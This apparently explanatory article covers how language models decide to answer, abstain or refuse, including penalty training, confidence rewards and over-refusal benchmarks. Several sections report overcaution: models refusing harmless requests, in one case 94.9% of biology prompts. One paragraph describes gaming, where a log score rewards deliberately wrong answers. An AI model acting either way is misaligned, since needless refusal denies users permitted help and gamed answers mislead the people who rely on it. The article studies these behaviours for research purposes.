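Telling models the scoring rule helps only if they act on it. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models of the time that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, even though a penalty of 100 makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that instructions can't override training that rewarded any answer more than abstaining.

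Later tests suggest that the wording of the instructions matters more than this conclusion allows. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with a stated threshold of 75%. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. The models still did not apply the threshold, however. Raising it from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it.

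Moon also told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they scored 0.04. Better knowledge of their own limits would therefore not have been enough to make them follow the threshold.

Larger models may do better. Moon reports that in a 2026 case study by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than a model that always abstained would have. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at the strictest threshold. A benchmark that states a threshold could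 measure how well its wording suits each model.

### Training with a penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues also varied the reward used in training, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. They trained copies of a small language model on logic puzzles, with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*k* for a wrong answer. The copies differed only in the penalty, except that the one trained without a penalty also had slightly different settings.

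The model trained without a penalty almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. A model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and its error rate was below 2%. It had therefore learned to identify the puzzles it was likely to get wrong.

A second experiment used competition mathematics problems and a somewhat larger model. The table shows its published results and the score each version would earn per 100 problems under different grading rules.

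| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 89 | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 88 | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 63 | 60 | 35 |

Each version does best under the penalty it was trained with. Training with a penalty of 10 led to about 26 fewer correct answers and 9 fewer wrong ones per 100 problems than training with no penalty. If the model would otherwise have answered like the version without a penalty, about 75% of the answers it withheld would have been right. That is below the 91% threshold implied by a penalty of 10, so withholding them was worthwhile.

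*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstaining controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained a model with a reward based on whether a response contained factual errors. After this training, the model abstained on 55% of the questions in one factual test, mostly ones it would otherwise have got wrong.

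Training with a penalty for wrong answers can also make a model abstain too often. On the logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 produced a model that abstained on everything. *KARL* (2026) reports a similar collapse with a penalty of only 1 and explains why it happens. Many training methods sample several responses to the same question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, every abstention scores above average, even if the model could have learned to solve the problem with more training. Once every response is an abstention, they all score the same and the model learns nothing more from that question.

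*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) finds that the danger of collapse arises when the starting model answers nearly everything and loses points on average. Penalties are meant to improve this kind of model. Collapse isn't inevitable, though. With a penalty of 10, the puzzle model at one point abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles but later on only 10%, while still abstaining on most of the harder ones.

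Training one model to obey whatever threshold the user states is harder. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of stated penalties, but it responded to them only weakly. Moon trained a model to follow two stated thresholds and found that it didn't follow others consistently. After training at four thresholds, the model answered less often as the threshold rose, but it still failed a test that Moon had specified in advance.

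### Rewarding honest confidence

A penalty for wrong answers builds one confidence threshold for answering into the model, which is useful only to people who have similar views of how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. If the model reports an accurate probability with each answer, users can set their own thresholds. Ordinary grading doesn't encourage this, because a correct answer earns 1 point whether the model calls it certain or a wild guess.

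Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward the stated confidence as well as the answer. If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the model's stated confidence, the reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the average reward works out as

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

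The second term is smallest when the model reports *q* = *p*. The average reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. A model that is 30% sure earns 0.09 on average if it reports 30% confidence, but −0.4 if it reports 100%. An answer given with 100% confidence earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, the same as a guess under a penalty of 1. Reporting zero confidence always earns 0, like abstaining.

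Some proper scores would make a deliberately wrong answer score better than an honest one here. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0, while an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn about −0.31 on average. The model would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer whenever its best answer was less than about 65% likely to be right.

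Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that require combining information from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so the model would often lack the information it needed. They compared it with a model trained only on whether its answers were correct. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting answers into ten bands by confidence.

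| Model | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only on correctness was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had always reported 100% confidence. The confidence reward almost eliminated the calibration error on the trained task with little loss of accuracy. In a second experiment, on mathematics, it reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged.

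The model trained with the confidence reward also learned to write an analysis of its uncertainty, so Damani and colleagues tested how much the analysis contributed to its better calibration. Asking the other model for the same analysis reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence reward had an error of only 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training with the reward.

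A separate program trained to predict whether the correctness-only model was right did nearly as well on the trained task, with an error of 0.07. On the six other tests, its error was 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the confidence reward. An error of 0.21 is still large, and the model trained with the confidence reward remained overconfident on unfamiliar questions, where its confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. A version with an extra warm-up stage before the mathematics training was better calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects was only 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the correctness-only model.

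Mohamadi and colleagues, a separate group, ran a partial check. On competition mathematics, they trained a model with a similar confidence reward and had it answer only when its stated confidence exceeded the threshold. It matched their penalty-trained models when errors carried no penalty, but scored lower when they did, especially when the penalty was large. This may be because the Brier score, like CRP loss, gives extreme cost ratios little influence, so the model has little incentive to distinguish 90% from 99%. When the penalty is known and high, training directly on it may work better.

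### Needless refusal

A model can also err by declining too often. *Know2Guess* (2026) measured both errors by mixing questions that models should answer with questions they should decline. Qwen3-8B declined all the questions it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered. For Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, the rates were 94% and 4%, so it was much better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

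Refusing a harmless request because it looks dangerous is a similar error. Suppose developers penalize helping with a harmful request 99 times as heavily as refusing a harmless one. Like Nesse's smoke detector, the model should then err toward caution, refusing whenever the chance of harm is above 1%, even though nearly all requests close to that threshold are harmless. If needless refusals carry no penalty at all, the model should refuse any request with the slightest chance of harm. This is the reverse of a test with no penalty for wrong answers, on which the model should always guess.

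*OPIUM* (2026) made models more cautious by adding a "refusal" signal to their internal activity, without changing any reward. It tested them on harmful requests and on harmless requests that look dangerous. Its method, also called OPIUM, chooses a signal that is less likely to block harmless requests. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Version | Complied with harmful requests | Fully complied with harmless requests |
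|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.5% | 56.3% |
| Standard refusal signal | 14.1% | 38.4% |
| OPIUM | 27.5% | 61.3% |

The standard signal reduced compliance with harmful requests and full compliance with harmless ones by about 18 percentage points each. If 1 request in 100 were harmful and real requests resembled those in the tests, it would block about 96 full answers to harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevented. Most real requests look less suspicious than the harmless ones in this test, so the true ratio would probably be lower. OPIUM gave fewer harmful answers and more full answers to harmless requests than the original model, which a change in the refusal threshold alone wouldn't normally achieve.

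*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured how often 21 models refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones, and found almost no correlation between the two error rates (−0.03). With only 21 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to +0.41. Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless requests and complied with 0.3% of harmful ones, while Airavata did worse on both, at 40.7% and 11.7%. A stricter threshold can still trade one error for the other within each model, while differences in the ability to recognize harm hide this trade-off when models are compared.

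*RefusalBench* (2026) gave many models the same biology research prompts. Refusal rates ranged from 0.6% for three models, including Llama 3.3 70B, to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate, harmless requests. A heavy penalty for harmful answers could cause these refusals, but so could poor recognition of harm or a separate filter. Establishing that the penalty was responsible would require comparing copies of one model that differ only in the penalties for harmful compliance and needless refusal, the kind of experiment Mohamadi and colleagues ran for wrong answers.

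### Checking a model against its costs

Suppose a pharmacy wants a language model to answer customers' questions and pass the rest to a pharmacist. It can check whether the model is too bold or too cautious as follows:

1. **State the value of each outcome.** The pharmacy decides that a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs 9 and passing a question on costs 0.2 for the pharmacist's time.
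2. **Compute the threshold.** Answering is better when *q* − 9(1 − *q*) is greater than −0.2, so the model should answer when it is more than 88% likely to be right.
3. **Compare confidence with accuracy.** The pharmacy makes the model answer every test question and state its confidence, even where it would prefer to abstain. It then groups the answers by stated confidence and subtracts the accuracy of each group from its average confidence. A positive result means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence.
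4. **Test the decisions.** The pharmacy lets the model abstain and states several thresholds. The model should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one.

The groups near the threshold matter most. If the model claims 90% confidence on 400 questions but gets only 312 right, its accuracy is 78%, a gap of +12 percentage points with a standard error of about 2. Its answers lose 1.2 points each on average, so the pharmacy should pass these questions on to the pharmacist. If the model claims 80% confidence on 400 questions and gets 376 right, its accuracy is 94%. Those answers gain 0.4 points each on average, so passing the questions on because of the stated 80% would waste the pharmacist's time.

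The pharmacy can correct both errors outside the model by replacing each stated confidence with the accuracy measured at that confidence level, then applying the 88% threshold to that accuracy. It should repeat the test when the kind of question changes. Moon found that such a correction, fitted on one set of trivia questions, did worse on another set at a 75% threshold than offering the model the option to abstain.

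The same procedure works for refusals, with the probability that a request is harmful in place of the probability that an answer is right. The test needs both harmful and harmless requests, weighted by how often each occurs in real use. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test with only harmful requests.
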